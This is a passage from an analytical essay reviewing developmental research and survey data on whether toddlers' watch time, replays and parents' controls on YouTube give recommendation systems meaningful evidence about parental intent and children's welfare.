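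Experiments that interrupt children give better evidence. Three- to five-year-olds took longer to turn toward a distracting slide if they had been looking at the television for more than 15 seconds. In *Preschool children's attention to television*, Lorch and Castle (1997) had 35 five-year-olds watch *Sesame Street* while responding as quickly as possible to occasional sounds. Pempek and colleagues report that the children responded more slowly during looks of more than 15 seconds, which suggests that the program was taking up more of their attention. In Richards and Cronise's study of 6- to 24-month-olds, heart rate fell as a look went on, which is a common sign of sustained attention in infants.

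Inertia makes watch time harder to interpret, since a child keeps looking partly because she has already been looking. A video she watches for ten minutes is not necessarily ten times as appealing as one she watches for one minute. It may only have been playing when she settled into a long look.

Richards and Cronise describe inertia as holding the eyes to the medium rather than to particular parts of the story, and they cite evidence from college students that it can carry a look from a drama into the commercials. When autoplay starts another video, a toddler may therefore keep watching partly because of attention built up during the previous one, but a log of minutes would count all of that viewing toward the new video. Applying the finding to toddlers and autoplay is an extrapolation.

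Inertia doesn't require understanding. Six-month-olds' looks followed a lognormal curve whether they watched abstract patterns or the film, and their heart rates fell in a similar way. A single long look therefore doesn't show that a child understands what she sees. The evidence of understanding in the *Teletubbies* experiment came from comparing children of the same age, in the same chair, watching two versions of the same program.

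However, Pempek and colleagues suggest that inertia keeps infants looking across a cut long enough to notice that the action continues, which could help them learn to follow video.

### Familiar videos and replays

Repetition can affect where toddlers look. This matters because they often watch the same video many times, and a replay seems like stronger evidence of its value than a first viewing. In a memory study by Sonne and colleagues, 38 children aged 18 months each watched a silent 30-second cartoon four times in a row. Some saw a crab puncture a ball, and the others saw a snowman bounce a hat onto his head. Two weeks later, both cartoons played side by side, and the children spent 65% of their looking time on the familiar one.

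The experimenters chose which cartoon each child saw first and balanced the two across the group, so the preference can't have come from one cartoon being better. Two minutes of exposure led the children to look almost twice as long at the familiar cartoon two weeks later. A recommender could therefore shape a child's preferences through what it shows her first, even if she never chooses anything.

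Exposure alone wasn't enough. Another 33 children saw a version so heavily pixelated that adults couldn't identify the characters, though the colors and movement remained. A further 36 saw the cartoon cut into one-second pieces and shuffled. Neither group preferred the familiar cartoon two weeks later. Sonne and colleagues conclude that 18-month-olds need a meaningful storyline to remember a cartoon. Some researchers caution that a child who looks equally at both cartoons may still remember the familiar one, so the lack of a preference is weaker evidence than the first group's preference. Still, a toddler who keeps returning to a video may have followed it well enough to remember it.

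Pempek and colleagues also describe a study of children aged 12 to 18 months who watched *Sesame Street* or *Baby Mozart* at home. Those who had seen the video before looked at it 70% of the time, compared with 59% for those who hadn't. Parents' support was linked to a larger difference. Children whose parents gave them the most support while they watched looked 79% of the time, compared with 47% for those whose parents gave the least. Because this support varied, ranking the videos by looking time would have attributed some of the parents' influence to the videos.

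Replays on a platform are harder to interpret than these experiments because the log may not record who wanted the video again. Sandra Calvert has suggested that children repeat videos to understand them, which fits the finding that they look longer at a familiar story. But in many memory experiments, infants look longer at the unfamiliar item. One theory is that they prefer a new item when their memory of the familiar one is recent, and the familiar one when that memory is older. A replay shows at most that a child recognizes a video and is willing to watch it again.

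### Features that steer the eye

Salient features can help a child understand a program when movement and contrast direct her toward the part of the picture that helps her follow it. Wass and Smith (2014), in *Visual motherese*, tested whether toddler television does this. They took five minutes from each of seven programs on CBeebies, the BBC's channel for children up to six, and seven programs for adults. In each second of video, coders marked the face of whoever was speaking. Software measured brightness, color, visual clutter and flicker (the change in brightness from one frame to the next), and Wass and Smith tested which of these predicted where the speaker's face would be.

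Visual clutter predicted the location of the speaker's face better in toddler programs than in adult ones, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Flicker also tended to be closer to the speaker's face in the toddler programs. But these programs had no more flicker overall, and their shots were longer, averaging 7.3 seconds compared with 3.3. The program makers seem to have placed movement and contrast where they would help toddlers find the speaker, without adding more cuts.

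Some of this may be due to animation. Adult animations scored 0.55 for clutter, and with so few programs, Wass and Smith couldn't reliably distinguish that from the toddler programs' 0.59. They analyzed the programs rather than any child's gaze, so they didn't show that the technique works. Their results suggest that when movement draws a long look from a child, it may have helped her follow the story or merely kept her looking.

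The videos that toddlers watch online are often fast-paced. In *A machine learning model to automatically identify fast-paced online videos for children*, Christensen, Roy and colleagues (2025) cite a study of 426 YouTube videos from the viewing histories of 47 children under three. Coders rated 73% of the videos as fast-paced, meaning they had rapid cuts or introduced new ideas more often than every 20 seconds. This doesn't show that the children preferred fast videos, because there is no figure for the share of videos available to them that were fast.

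Experiments suggest that a fast pace attracts young children's attention. Christensen and colleagues describe one in which infants of 6, 9 and 12 months looked more at fast-paced clips from baby DVDs than at slow ones, with the largest effect at 6 and 9 months. In another, three- and four-year-olds attended more to a fast-paced episode of *Postman Pat* than to a slow one, but the three-year-olds paid more attention to a later task after the slow episode. Whether fast videos harm children is a separate question.

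Christensen and colleagues also trained software to detect pace from the amount of motion between frames. When it labeled a video as fast, human coders agreed 85% of the time, which is only a modest improvement on guessing because 72% of the training videos were fast. The improvement was larger for videos it labeled as slow. Coders agreed with those labels 83% of the time, although only about 27% of the training videos were slow. A platform could use similar software to estimate how much of a video's watch time comes from its pace, but the software can't measure whether the pace suits the content.

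Simpler visual features explain much less. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (Hunter, Wong and Oakes, 2026) measured how long 107 infants aged 5 to 12 months and 79 toddlers aged 13 to 21 months looked at photographs of ordinary scenes, such as kitchens and landscapes. The researchers counted the edges in each picture, meaning the places where brightness changes abruptly, and calculated the share that were close to horizontal or vertical. Infants of 10 to 12 months looked longer at pictures with more edges, but the number of edges made no reliable difference to how long toddlers looked. Toddlers of 19 to 21 months looked longest at pictures with a moderate share of horizontal and vertical edges.

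These effects were small. Edges and age together explained 4 or 5% of the variation in infants' looking and less than 1% in toddlers'. The variances that Hunter and colleagues report also imply that, for toddlers, differences between pictures accounted for only about 2% of the remaining variation, while differences between children accounted for about 34%. The other 64% was variation from one viewing to the next that neither explained. A toddler's looking time therefore revealed much more about the toddler than about the picture. The imbalance is probably smaller on YouTube, because videos vary more than six-second views of ordinary scenes and a platform can compare a child with herself. But a platform would need many viewings to learn much about any one video.

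Salient effects can fail to hold older children's attention. Kaefer and Neuman (2025), in *Attention to text in video predicts young children's orthographic knowledge*, tracked preschoolers' eyes during videos that used movement, sound and visual effects to highlight written words. The 66 children in the first study, who were about four years and four months old, looked at the words for 7% of the time the words were on screen. The 59 slightly younger children in the second study did so for 3% of the time. Both groups mostly looked at the pictures that showed what the words meant. Effects alone couldn't keep their eyes on text that most of them couldn't read, at least with a picture nearby. These children were mostly past toddlerhood, so the result is better support for Anderson's account than evidence about two-year-olds.

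### Why psychologists can use looking time

A serious objection to dismissing watch time is that developmental psychologists rely heavily on how long infants look, because infants can't answer questions. Much of what we know about infants' memory and perception comes from looking time, as does most of the evidence above. If researchers can learn this much from looking time, it seems odd to call it worthless to a platform.

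In a well-designed experiment, a child's looking can show that she notices a difference, remembers a cartoon or follows a sequence of shots. But researchers get these results by controlling conditions that a video platform doesn't. They know the child's age, decide what she sees, balance the order, keep the parent from interfering and check where her eyes are. They also discard a lot of data that would stay in a platform's log. Sonne and colleagues excluded 23 children from their first study, 15 of them because they had looked too little at the cartoons. Hunter and colleagues dropped infants' trials that didn't begin with the child looking at the center of the screen.

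Psychologists draw narrower conclusions from looking time than a video recommender requires. In a memory experiment, a child who looks longer at either the new picture or the old one has shown that she remembers the old one, because the researcher is testing only whether she can tell them apart. Ranking videos by viewing time assumes that longer looking means a better video, which these experiments were not designed to show.

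From about 18 months, long looks can be fair evidence that a child is following a video, and she is unlikely to get much from a story she can't follow. But she can also follow a video of hands unwrapping one chocolate egg after another, perhaps more easily than she can follow a good picture book. The distorted-video experiments changed whether a program made sense and kept nearly everything else the same, so they didn't test whether toddlers look longer at videos that do them more good. To test that, researchers would have to compare videos that toddlers follow equally well but that differ in how much good they do.

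## Do parents' wishes reach the ranking system?

A toddler's behavior is hard to interpret, but the parent who handed over the tablet usually knows why she did it. If the log reflected her reasons, toddlers' viewing data could be more useful than the child's taps and glances alone.

### How many toddlers watch, and why

For *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,054 American parents of children aged 12 or younger. Its chapter *How parents describe their kids' tech use* gives these figures for the youngest:

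| Child's age | Ever watches YouTube, 2025 | Watches daily, 2025 | Watched daily, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 62% | 35% | 24% |
| 2 to 4 | 84% | 51% | 38% |

Neither age group matches toddlerhood exactly, but most American toddlers evidently watch YouTube at least sometimes, and a large minority, and perhaps half, watch it every day. Common Sense Media's *The 2025 Common Sense Census* (2025) found that 40% of American children have a tablet by age 2.

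According to Ofcom's *Children's Media Use and Attitudes* (2026), the British regulator's 2025 report covered children from age three, and its 2026 report covers them from six months. In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 65% of parents with a child between six months and two years old say the child goes online, and 85% say the child looks at screens. Going online could mean a video call with a grandparent, so the 65% may include children who don't watch videos online.

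Parents often hand over a device for reasons that have little to do with any particular video. Among parents whose child under five uses a smartphone, 65% told Pew Research Center that they allow it to calm the child down, compared with 34% of parents whose child is 5 to 12. Across all ages, most parents also mentioned entertainment and most mentioned learning. The question covered all phone use, so the answers are only a rough guide to why parents put on videos.

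In Michigan Public's *Tablets for tots?* (2025), Sonny Thadani, a father of three, says his children use screens on car rides, on flights and at busy times at home when he has no help. YouTube knows that families use its videos when parents are busy at home. When it announced an autoplay switch for its children's app in 2021, it described families who listen to nursery rhymes "while cooking dinner," according to Gizmodo.

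### Why cooking and the alphabet look the same

Suppose two fathers put on the same six-minute alphabet video. One sits with his son and wants him to learn some letters. The other wants twenty minutes to cook. If both boys let the video run to the end, both log entries will show the same video and channel, six minutes watched and a watch ratio of one, but neither will include the father's reason for playing it.

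Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the problem precise:

odds of a lesson, given the log = odds before × P(log | lesson) / P(log | cooking)

If lessons and cooking sessions produce the same log equally often, the log doesn't help a platform tell them apart. The time of day might be a hint, since people tend to cook at half past five, but it doesn't show which video the father would have preferred.

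A good lesson might even look worse than an unattended session. A father who is teaching may stop the video to ask what begins with B, and then never go back to it. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 sessions with this video are lessons, and the video runs to the end in 60% of lessons and 90% of other sessions. That gives 18 completed lessons and 63 other completed sessions, so a completed session has a 22% chance of being a lesson, compared with 30% for all sessions. If the goal were to promote lessons, a system that rewarded completed views would favor the wrong sessions.

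For the father who is cooking, however, watch time is a meaningful measure. He wanted his son occupied, and a video that holds the boy's attention for twenty minutes does this better than one he abandons after three. Much the same is true for parents who want to calm a child. So the claim that toddlers' engagement has almost no link to parental intent is too strong when parents only want to keep the child busy.

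Watch time reflects the father's wishes only up to a point. He wants the videos to stop once dinner is ready, but the platform keeps counting minutes after that. In the invented session with the counting song, he planned on about twelve minutes of video and the log recorded sixty. Watch time also doesn't show that he approved of the videos that kept the toddler busy. He might have turned off half of them if he had been in the room.

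### What a parent can do about it

Parents can correct the signals from their child's viewing in several ways, and YouTube Kids offers more of them than the main YouTube site. The table lists the main ones in YouTube Kids, as YouTube's help pages describe them.

| What the parent does | Effect on recommendations | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for a video | Searches help determine what the app recommends | The child can search too |
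| Approves videos, channels or collections | The app recommends only approved material | The child can no longer search, and someone has to choose the material |
| Blocks a video or channel | The blocked material disappears | Similar videos from other channels remain |
| Pauses watch history | New views stop counting | The parent has to do it before the session |
| Clears history | Recommendations start afresh | Good choices vanish along with bad ones |

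Searches probably convey the most about what a parent wants, because someone who types "letter B song" has named what they want. But the platform has to know who typed or spoke the search. In Heilweil's *YouTube's kids app has a rabbit hole problem*, a media professor describes how his two-year-old finds trick-shot videos in the app by saying words like "ball" and "trick" into voice search. The platform can learn quite well what the boy likes from those searches, but nothing about what his father wanted.

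Approving content is the most thorough control, but the parent has to open the app's settings on the child's device, solve a multiplication problem or enter a passcode, choose the child's profile, type the account password, and then pick from the available videos, channels and collections. Partners or YouTube's own staff assemble the collections, so a parent can approve one without having seen most of its contents. Approval determines which videos the app may recommend, but the child's viewing can still affect which of them it recommends most.

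Blocking has a similar weakness, since it removes one item but leaves similar ones. Tahir (2026), in *The algorithm knows my child*, interviewed a mother in Pakistan who presses dislike on videos she considers unsuitable for her seven-year-old but still sees similar ones from other channels. On the main site, parents can also choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", as the American Academy of Pediatrics advises. Those buttons affect recommendations for the account that is open, which is often the parent's.

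Children can also use some of the controls. YouTube lets either the parent or the child clear the history of a profile that belongs to the parent's account. A child with her own Google account can block content from the page she is watching, though only a parent can unblock it. A toddler is unlikely to find these settings on purpose, but a platform that treated every block as a parent's judgement would sometimes be wrong.

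Parents also give the ranking system far fewer signals than their children do. A child who watches six-minute videos for an hour a day adds about 300 views a month. A conscientious parent might block two channels and approve one in the same month. Unless engineers give those three actions much more weight, the 300 views will have far more influence on the rankings.

No control in the table lets a parent say how long the session should last. YouTube Kids has had a timer, but when Heilweil wrote about it, parents could set it for an hour at most and had to set it again every time. They also couldn't turn off autoplay in the app then, though they can now.

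On YouTube's main site, it is no longer clear whether autoplay is on by default for adults. A YouTube help page listed it as on for them in March 2025, but the page now gives a default only for ages 13 to 17, for whom it is off. According to the page, the setting can also differ between devices, so autoplay may still run on the family tablet after a mother turns it off on her phone. When YouTube introduced the defaults for young people, the parenting site Fatherly pointed out that they wouldn't help when a parent hands a child the parent's phone.

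### What goes missing on videos made for kids

A parent who stays on the main site has fewer ways to respond to children's videos than to other videos. Under American privacy law, creators must mark videos aimed at children as "made for kids", and YouTube's *Watching "made for kids" content* lists what viewers then lose. They can't comment, get notifications, use the miniplayer, or save the video to a playlist or to Watch Later. ("Autoplay on home" is on the list too, but this seems to mean previews in the home feed, not the next video starting by itself.)

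The playlist matters most here because a mother who saved twelve good videos for her son would have given YouTube a clear, deliberate record of her wishes, and could easily have played only those twelve. The law is meant to protect children's data, but in applying it YouTube has removed one of the better ways for parents to tell it what they want.

The list of missing features does not include likes or recommendations based on watch history. But YouTube says it limits the data it collects on these videos, so the log may contain less than it does for adult programs. YouTube also treats data from anyone watching them as a child's, whatever the viewer's age, so a father who watches a counting song alone to check it is treated the same as his daughter.

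YouTube usually relies on satisfaction surveys when watch time is ambiguous, but these work poorly for toddlers' viewing. The surveys ask whether a video was good, and a parent who was cooking while it played didn't see it. A toddler holding the tablet when the question appears may answer it by touching the screen accidentally. YouTube says it uses "user feedback" to improve recommendations in its children's app, but it doesn't say whose feedback or how much it counts.

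### When a toddler uses a parent's account

On a shared account, a child's viewing can also distort the parent's recommendations. A father who lends his daughter his phone may find his recommendations full of nursery rhymes. Spotify has described this problem in more detail than YouTube has, and has built a feature to deal with it.

In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an engineer explains that the company's systems had treated everything a person played as representative of their taste. This failed when people played music to fall asleep or work out, played it for someone else, such as their children, or shared an account. Sleep music made up more than 30% of the engineer's own listening and had taken over the weekly recommendations. Colleagues had the same complaint, and children's music was among the most common causes.

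In February 2023, Spotify added a button that excludes a playlist from the listener's taste profile, its term for what it infers from a person's listening. The engineers applied the exclusion to past plays as well as future ones, because a year of white noise would otherwise affect recommendations for months. They didn't extend it to similar music, because they couldn't know whether the listener wanted that. A song on an excluded playlist still counts if the listener plays it from somewhere else. Spotify later extended the button to single tracks, and gave "your kids' go-to song" as an example of when to use it.

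By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used the button. They were playing about 4% more recommended music than before, and nearly 10% more music overall. People who repair their recommendations probably care about them more than most, so the button may not have caused all of the increase. Success was also measured by listening, the kind of measure that had misled the system. Still, with so many people using the button, plays on behalf of someone else are clearly common enough to be worth removing.

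Spotify's button excludes a child's plays because they are noise when recommending music to the parent. But when a father puts the *Bluey* theme on repeat for his daughter, he is deliberately choosing it for her. Those plays are fairly good evidence of what he wanted her to hear, even though they reveal little about his own taste. Excluding them improves his recommendations but discards information about his intentions as a parent.

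YouTube's nearest equivalents are cruder. In YouTube Kids, pausing the history affects only new views and clearing it removes everything, so a parent can't use either to exclude only one afternoon's views afterward. A separate profile for the child keeps her viewing out of the father's recommendations if he opens it before handing over the device. On televisions, a parent can also set a four-digit code that keeps children out of older family members' accounts. Even if these tools separated each person's views perfectly, the records wouldn't show who had chosen the videos.

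### How intent gets through anyway

The best evidence against the claim is that parents often choose what their toddlers watch. Another mother in Tahir's article usually picks programs for her three-year-old, although he sometimes gets hold of her phone and picks his own. One family is weak evidence of how common this is, but the pattern is plausible because toddlers can't type the name of a show.

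If parents start most sessions, then the first video in each carries real information about what they wanted. How much of the whole log this amounts to depends on how long sessions run:

share of views a parent chose = (share of sessions a parent starts) / (average number of videos per session)

If parents start 80% of sessions but choose only the first video in each, their share of the views depends on how long sessions run. Assuming sessions are of similar length, parents chose 8% of the views if each session runs to ten videos. If autoplay is off and sessions average two videos, they chose 40%. The autoplay default could therefore determine whether the same family's log reflects a fair amount of parental intent or very little.

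Parents can also show what they want by leaving a video on. Among parents whose child under two watches YouTube, 95% told Pew Research Center that they ever watch it with the child, as did 93% of those whose child is two to four. A parent who is watching too will presumably turn off a video they hate, so a full view suggests that they at least tolerated it. But "ever" could mean once a month, and parents who hand over a phone to get something done are busy with something else. The log doesn't distinguish viewing with a parent from viewing without one.

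Even a parent's choice of the first video only partly reflects her wishes. She may pick it because her son is shouting for it or because the app put it at the top of the screen. If she has learned that a video reliably stops his crying, she will choose it again, and that choice mostly reflects what holds his attention.

### What parents know, and what they get wrong

A parent has to know what is in the record to correct it, and YouTube doesn't make it especially easy to find out. A parent who wants to review the history in YouTube Kids has to use the child's own device, and YouTube's *Watch it again* says that the list of past videos covers only those played on that device. The survey figures can't settle how much parents know, because they also come from parents. A mother who doesn't realize that her son watches YouTube at his grandmother's, for example, can't report it to Pew.

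Some parents discover harmful videos only after their children have seen them. One mother told Heilweil that she thought YouTube Kids was a great app until autoplay led her six-year-old to an animated video that encouraged suicide. Until then, her continued use of the app would have looked like approval.

A parent can also know exactly what her child watches and still misjudge its effect on him. The mother of the three-year-old credits *Ms Rachel* and another program with much of his progress in speaking. She may be right, but three-year-olds pick up words quickly whatever they watch, and she can't see how he would have progressed without the programs.

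In *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?* (2010), Judy DeLoache and colleagues tested a best-selling vocabulary DVD for babies. Children aged 12 to 18 months who watched it at home for four weeks learned no more of its words than children who never saw it. The children who learned most didn't watch the DVD, but their parents tried to teach them the words during the day. Parents who liked the DVD tended to overestimate how much their child had learned from it, so if a platform had asked them to rate it, their ratings would have partly reflected learning that hadn't happened.

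## Do the videos toddlers watch most serve them well?

Parents can misjudge what a video does for their child, so their approval can't show whether a toddler's viewing is a guide to her welfare. A direct test would measure how children under three respond to each video, including how much of it they watch and how often they replay it. It would also need an independent measure of each video's value, which could come from trained raters who don't know how popular the video is, or from checking what children learned and how they slept and behaved afterwards. Researchers could then see whether the videos toddlers watched longest were also the better ones, after allowing for length, autoplay and position on the screen.

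A correlation near zero would support the claim that toddlers' engagement provides almost no evidence about their welfare. A strong correlation in either direction would refute it. Even if the correlation were negative, a platform could find good videos by looking for the ones toddlers abandoned.

No published study appears to have run this test on children under three, so the existing evidence is indirect. YouTube has the viewing data, but most of the ratings come from university researchers, who see only the videos that parents report.

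### What toddlers' viewing histories contain

The University of Michigan and Common Sense Media published an early content analysis in 2020. Nearly 200 parents of children aged eight or under listed the last ten videos their child had watched on the main YouTube site, according to Common Sense Media's *As Online Videos Dominate Young Kids' Screen Time*. Mostafavi reports in *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* that raters judged only about 4% of the more than 1,600 videos to have high educational value. Almost a quarter were educational in a shallow way, and 27% weren't appropriate for the child's age.

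Only 47 of these children were under three. The 426 videos mentioned earlier, which coders found to be mostly fast-paced, came from their viewing histories. Coders also found that 19% of the videos were made for infants and toddlers, 6% had a learning goal, 27% contained physical violence and 48% promoted products. Older siblings may have been the ones watching some of the violent videos.

The most detailed evidence on two-year-olds comes from Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*. They recruited 361 families with a child aged 24 to 26 months in a Midwestern state, and helped parents of regular viewers copy the links to the child's last ten YouTube videos. This produced 1,032 usable videos from 158 children. Trained coders watched each video for at least ten minutes, or to the end if it was shorter.

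| What the coders looked for | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| Flashy effects, giggles and other distracting decoration | 39.1% |
| Vicarious pleasure, such as watching others play with toys or eat candy | 48.6% |
| Branded products or places | 15.9% |
| Strong positive role modeling, such as discussing fairness | 15.4% |
| Severe negative role modeling, such as constant mocking | 5.7% |
| Shallow educational content | 33.0% |
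| Deeper educational content | 16.7% |

Reciting colors or numbers counted as shallow. To earn the higher mark, a video had to teach in a way that suits toddlers, for example by returning to an idea in several ways or asking a question and waiting. Woods and colleagues then combined the codes:

quality = positive role modeling + educational content − decoration − negative role modeling − branded content − vicarious pleasure

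Role modeling and educational content could each count for up to two points, and each of the other features for one. An alphabet song that only recites letters amid constant sparkles would gain one point for the letters and lose one for the sparkles. The average video scored 0.03 on a scale from −5 to 4.

The score deducts a point if a video, such as one of construction trucks, is satisfying to watch. Without that rule, the average would be about half a point higher. A parent who thinks enjoyment is good for a child could reasonably use a different formula.

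The share of videos with deeper educational content was higher than in the 2020 data, but the coding schemes and the children's ages differed, so the increase doesn't show that YouTube improved. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped write all of them, and the first two used data from the same families.

Like the figures on pace, these results can't show whether toddlers prefer weak videos, because nobody rated the videos they could have watched but didn't.

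### Do better videos get more views?

Two studies have compared ratings with public view counts, and their results differ. In the study of 426 videos, those with features that help toddlers follow what they see were more popular. Videos that named objects while showing them typically had 19.3 million views, compared with 4.2 million for those that didn't. Videos that directed attention to things, for instance by pointing, typically had 17.0 million, compared with 6.2 million for those that didn't. But fast-paced videos were also more popular, typically with 13.6 million views, compared with 1.5 million for slower ones.

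Naming and pointing are sound teaching techniques, but they don't make a video good for a child. They can also advertise a toy, as when an adult unwraps a doll, points at it and says its name. Toy videos did more naming and pointing than other videos, and 76% of the toy videos promoted products.

The view counts may mostly have separated nursery rhymes from videos for older children. Nearly all the popular videos were nursery-rhyme compilations. Only 8% of music videos contained physical violence, compared with 64% of gaming videos, but music videos were about as unlikely as other videos to have a learning goal. Popularity may therefore help identify which videos are made for small children, but not which of those are good.

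In *YouTube's ABCs and 123s*, Christensen and Cincebeaux (2024) studied 1,198 videos about early reading and math. Videos that addressed the viewer directly, for example by asking children to count along, had fewer views and likes, although joining in can help children understand a program. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Can YouTube help kids learn?* (2024), they suggest that children like these videos less and that YouTube may recommend them less often. But the videos were for children of prekindergarten and kindergarten age, who may not be making a considered judgement when they press "like". Low view counts could also have many causes besides YouTube's recommendations.

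View counts are a crude measure of toddlers' engagement. They include views by people of all ages, grow the longer a video is online, and depend partly on what YouTube has already recommended.

Some results from Woods and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Toddlers who spent more time each day watching television and videos didn't have clearly better or worse videos in their YouTube histories (the correlation between hours and quality was −0.06). With 158 children, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.22 and 0.10, so hours of viewing are at best a weak guide to quality. However, the hours were parents' estimates of viewing on a television. The comparison is also between children, so it doesn't show whether the same child stays longer with better videos.

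Woods and colleagues also found that educational content had a correlation of 0.09 with distracting decoration and −0.06 with vicarious pleasure. If decoration and pleasure hold a toddler's attention, a platform could learn very little from that attention about whether a video is educational. Flashy videos in this sample were, if anything, slightly more educational than others, contrary to the common worry that they are less so.

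Longer videos tended to have more educational content, with a correlation of 0.30. A platform that ranked videos by total minutes watched might favor educational ones a little, because a long video can be watched for longer. But longer videos also had more vicarious pleasure and branding. Coders may have had more chances to find any feature in a longer video.

### Family circumstances

How much a toddler watches may depend heavily on her family's situation. In Woods and colleagues' sample, 71.5% of the toddlers watched YouTube at least occasionally. These children watched television and videos for a median of 1.29 hours a day, compared with 0.61 hours for children who never used YouTube. YouTube viewing was more common among children whose parents were single or divorced, belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, or were unemployed or stayed at home. Viewers' parents also reported more symptoms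 of depression, although this link was no longer clear after adjustment for other differences.

Woods and colleagues suggest that some of these parents have less support and use YouTube to keep a toddler occupied. If so, long viewing hours could be better evidence of an overstretched parent than of a good video.

These signs of strain predicted whether toddlers watched YouTube, but not the quality of what they watched. Quality was higher among children from higher-income families and those who didn't attend childcare. Children who didn't attend childcare scored 0.64 points higher, about half the typical spread between children. Children at the upper quartile of family income, relative to needs, scored about 0.4 points higher than those at the lower quartile. Neither association was clear before adjustment, so both need confirmation in another sample. Higher-income parents may have more time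 and energy to choose videos, and parents without childcare may look for educational ones. Since most of the children watched on a parent's account, YouTube's recommendations may also have reflected the parent's own viewing.

Woods and colleagues expected toddlers with weaker self-control to watch flashier videos. They tested this with three tasks, including a snack-waiting test like the one in the tapping study, and found no relationship. This may be because parents still choose much of what two-year-olds watch. The measures may also have been too imprecise, since ten videos are a small sample of a child's viewing and many toddlers couldn't finish the tasks.

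The families were better educated than average, and children who used only YouTube Kids couldn't contribute links. Woods and colleagues think the results may overstate the quality of what American toddlers watch.

### What YouTube recommends

Studies of recommendations can show what a toddler might see next, but not how she would respond. Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, searched YouTube for 12 terms such as "Minecraft" and "MrBeast" on a new computer without signing in. After each video, they saved the grid of 12 recommendations and used a random number to choose the next video from it, until they had 20 grids per term. Of the 2,880 thumbnails, 79% used visually loud features such as bright colors or extreme facial expressions, and 41% showed or implied violence, danger or pranks.

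These searches were for children aged 6 to 11, and the researchers deliberately left out "baby shark". But the random choices resemble a toddler's accidental taps, because neither expresses a preference. Over the 20 steps, the thumbnails became slightly louder and had fewer gender stereotypes, and the other features showed no clear trend. Random choices didn't lead to steadily worse recommendations. The recommendations might differ for a signed-in account, since YouTube would have more history to use.

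Studies of YouTube's recommendations suggest that plainly unsuitable videos are uncommon, but that one often leads to another. Radesky and colleagues describe a study that found a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten recommendations of a search such as "Peppa Pig". *Systematic review*, a 2022 review of research on YouTube's recommendations, reports mixed results. In one study, recommendations rarely led from safe videos to unsafe ones but often led from one unsafe video to another.

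Videos made with artificial intelligence are a newer concern. The New York Times investigated them in February 2026, in an article reprinted by The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). Reporters watched videos from channels such as *CoComelon*, *Bluey* and *Ms Rachel*, then scrolled through the Shorts that YouTube recommended, 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos over several weeks. In one version of "Old MacDonald", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

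The widely repeated figure from this investigation, that more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals, comes from a single 15-minute session that followed *CoComelon*'s "Wheels on the Bus". The article doesn't give the rate for the other sessions or the number of videos in this one. At *Behind the Screen* (2026), a Brookings Institution panel discussion in July, Rachel Franz of the nonprofit Fairplay presented 40% as the general rate after popular preschool shows. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Times had found such videos throughout YouTube Kids, although the reporters had focused on Shorts and sent YouTube three examples from the children's app.

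The reporters were also adults scrolling on purpose, so they showed what YouTube offers rather than what toddlers watch. Still, a toddler can reach the same feed. One mother told the Times that her two-year-old had learned to scroll through Shorts while she made dinner. She removed the app after finding disturbing videos in her daughter's history.

YouTube's response is more informative than the 40% figure. After the Times sent the company five channels as examples, YouTube stopped all five from earning advertising money and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed the three videos from that app. The channels' views and watch time had apparently not prompted YouTube to act before the reporter emailed.

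A video made with AI isn't necessarily bad for a child. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive on the Brookings panel, said the important difference is whether the people making a video design it around child development. When PBS Kids tests unfinished programs with children, its staff check both whether the children stay interested and what they learn, then change anything that confuses or bores them or fails to teach what was intended.

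### Learning from a screen

Even a well-designed video may teach a toddler less than a person would, a gap psychologists call the video deficit. In a typical experiment, an adult demonstrates an action with a toy, either in the room or on a screen, and researchers see whether the child copies it. Guellai, Somogyi and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development*, report that six-month-olds copy a person on video just as well as a person in the room, but by 12 months children need about twice as many demonstrations from a video. Between 15 and 24 months, they also have trouble using a clue on a screen to find an object in the room.

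One explanation is that a flat, smaller and dimmer image gives children less information. Another is that children don't treat what they see on a screen as relevant to the room they are in. The second explanation fits the finding that children do better when the person on the screen responds to them in real time. In one experiment, toddlers found an object using clues from an adult who was interacting with them over video.

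Children are also much more likely to copy an action on a screen if a parent or the video itself describes it. So a toddler could learn almost nothing from a video that would have taught them something if a parent had been there to talk about it.

Repetition can partly make up for the deficit. If a one-year-old needs twice as many demonstrations from a screen as in person, a second viewing may help her learn, but only if the video contains something worth learning.

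### How heavy viewers turn out

Many studies have compared children who watch more with children who watch less. In a case-control study that Guellai and colleagues describe, children aged 15 to 48 months who watched television for two hours a day were about four times as likely to have a language delay. Those who also started before their first birthday were about six times as likely. The children with the most exposure to television were therefore the most likely to have a language delay, whereas a platform would want more minutes watched to indicate that children were better off.

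But these figures don't show that television caused the delays. A child who talks little may be harder to entertain, so her parents may put on more television. Poverty or exhaustion could also lead to both more television and less conversation. The choice of statistical method can also reverse the conclusion. One study found that babies aged 8 to 16 months knew fewer words for each daily hour they spent with baby videos. Other researchers reanalyzed the same data, and in one of their analyses, infants who watched nothing had weaker language than infants who watched a little.

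What children watch seems to matter more than how long they watch. In a study of bilingual toddlers, vocabulary was related to poor-quality viewing but not to the amount of viewing. The researchers counted viewing as poor quality if the program wasn't for children, the television was on in the background, the child watched alone, or the child had started watching very young. Only the first of these is a property of the program itself, so the same show could count as good or poor viewing depending on whether someone watched with the child.

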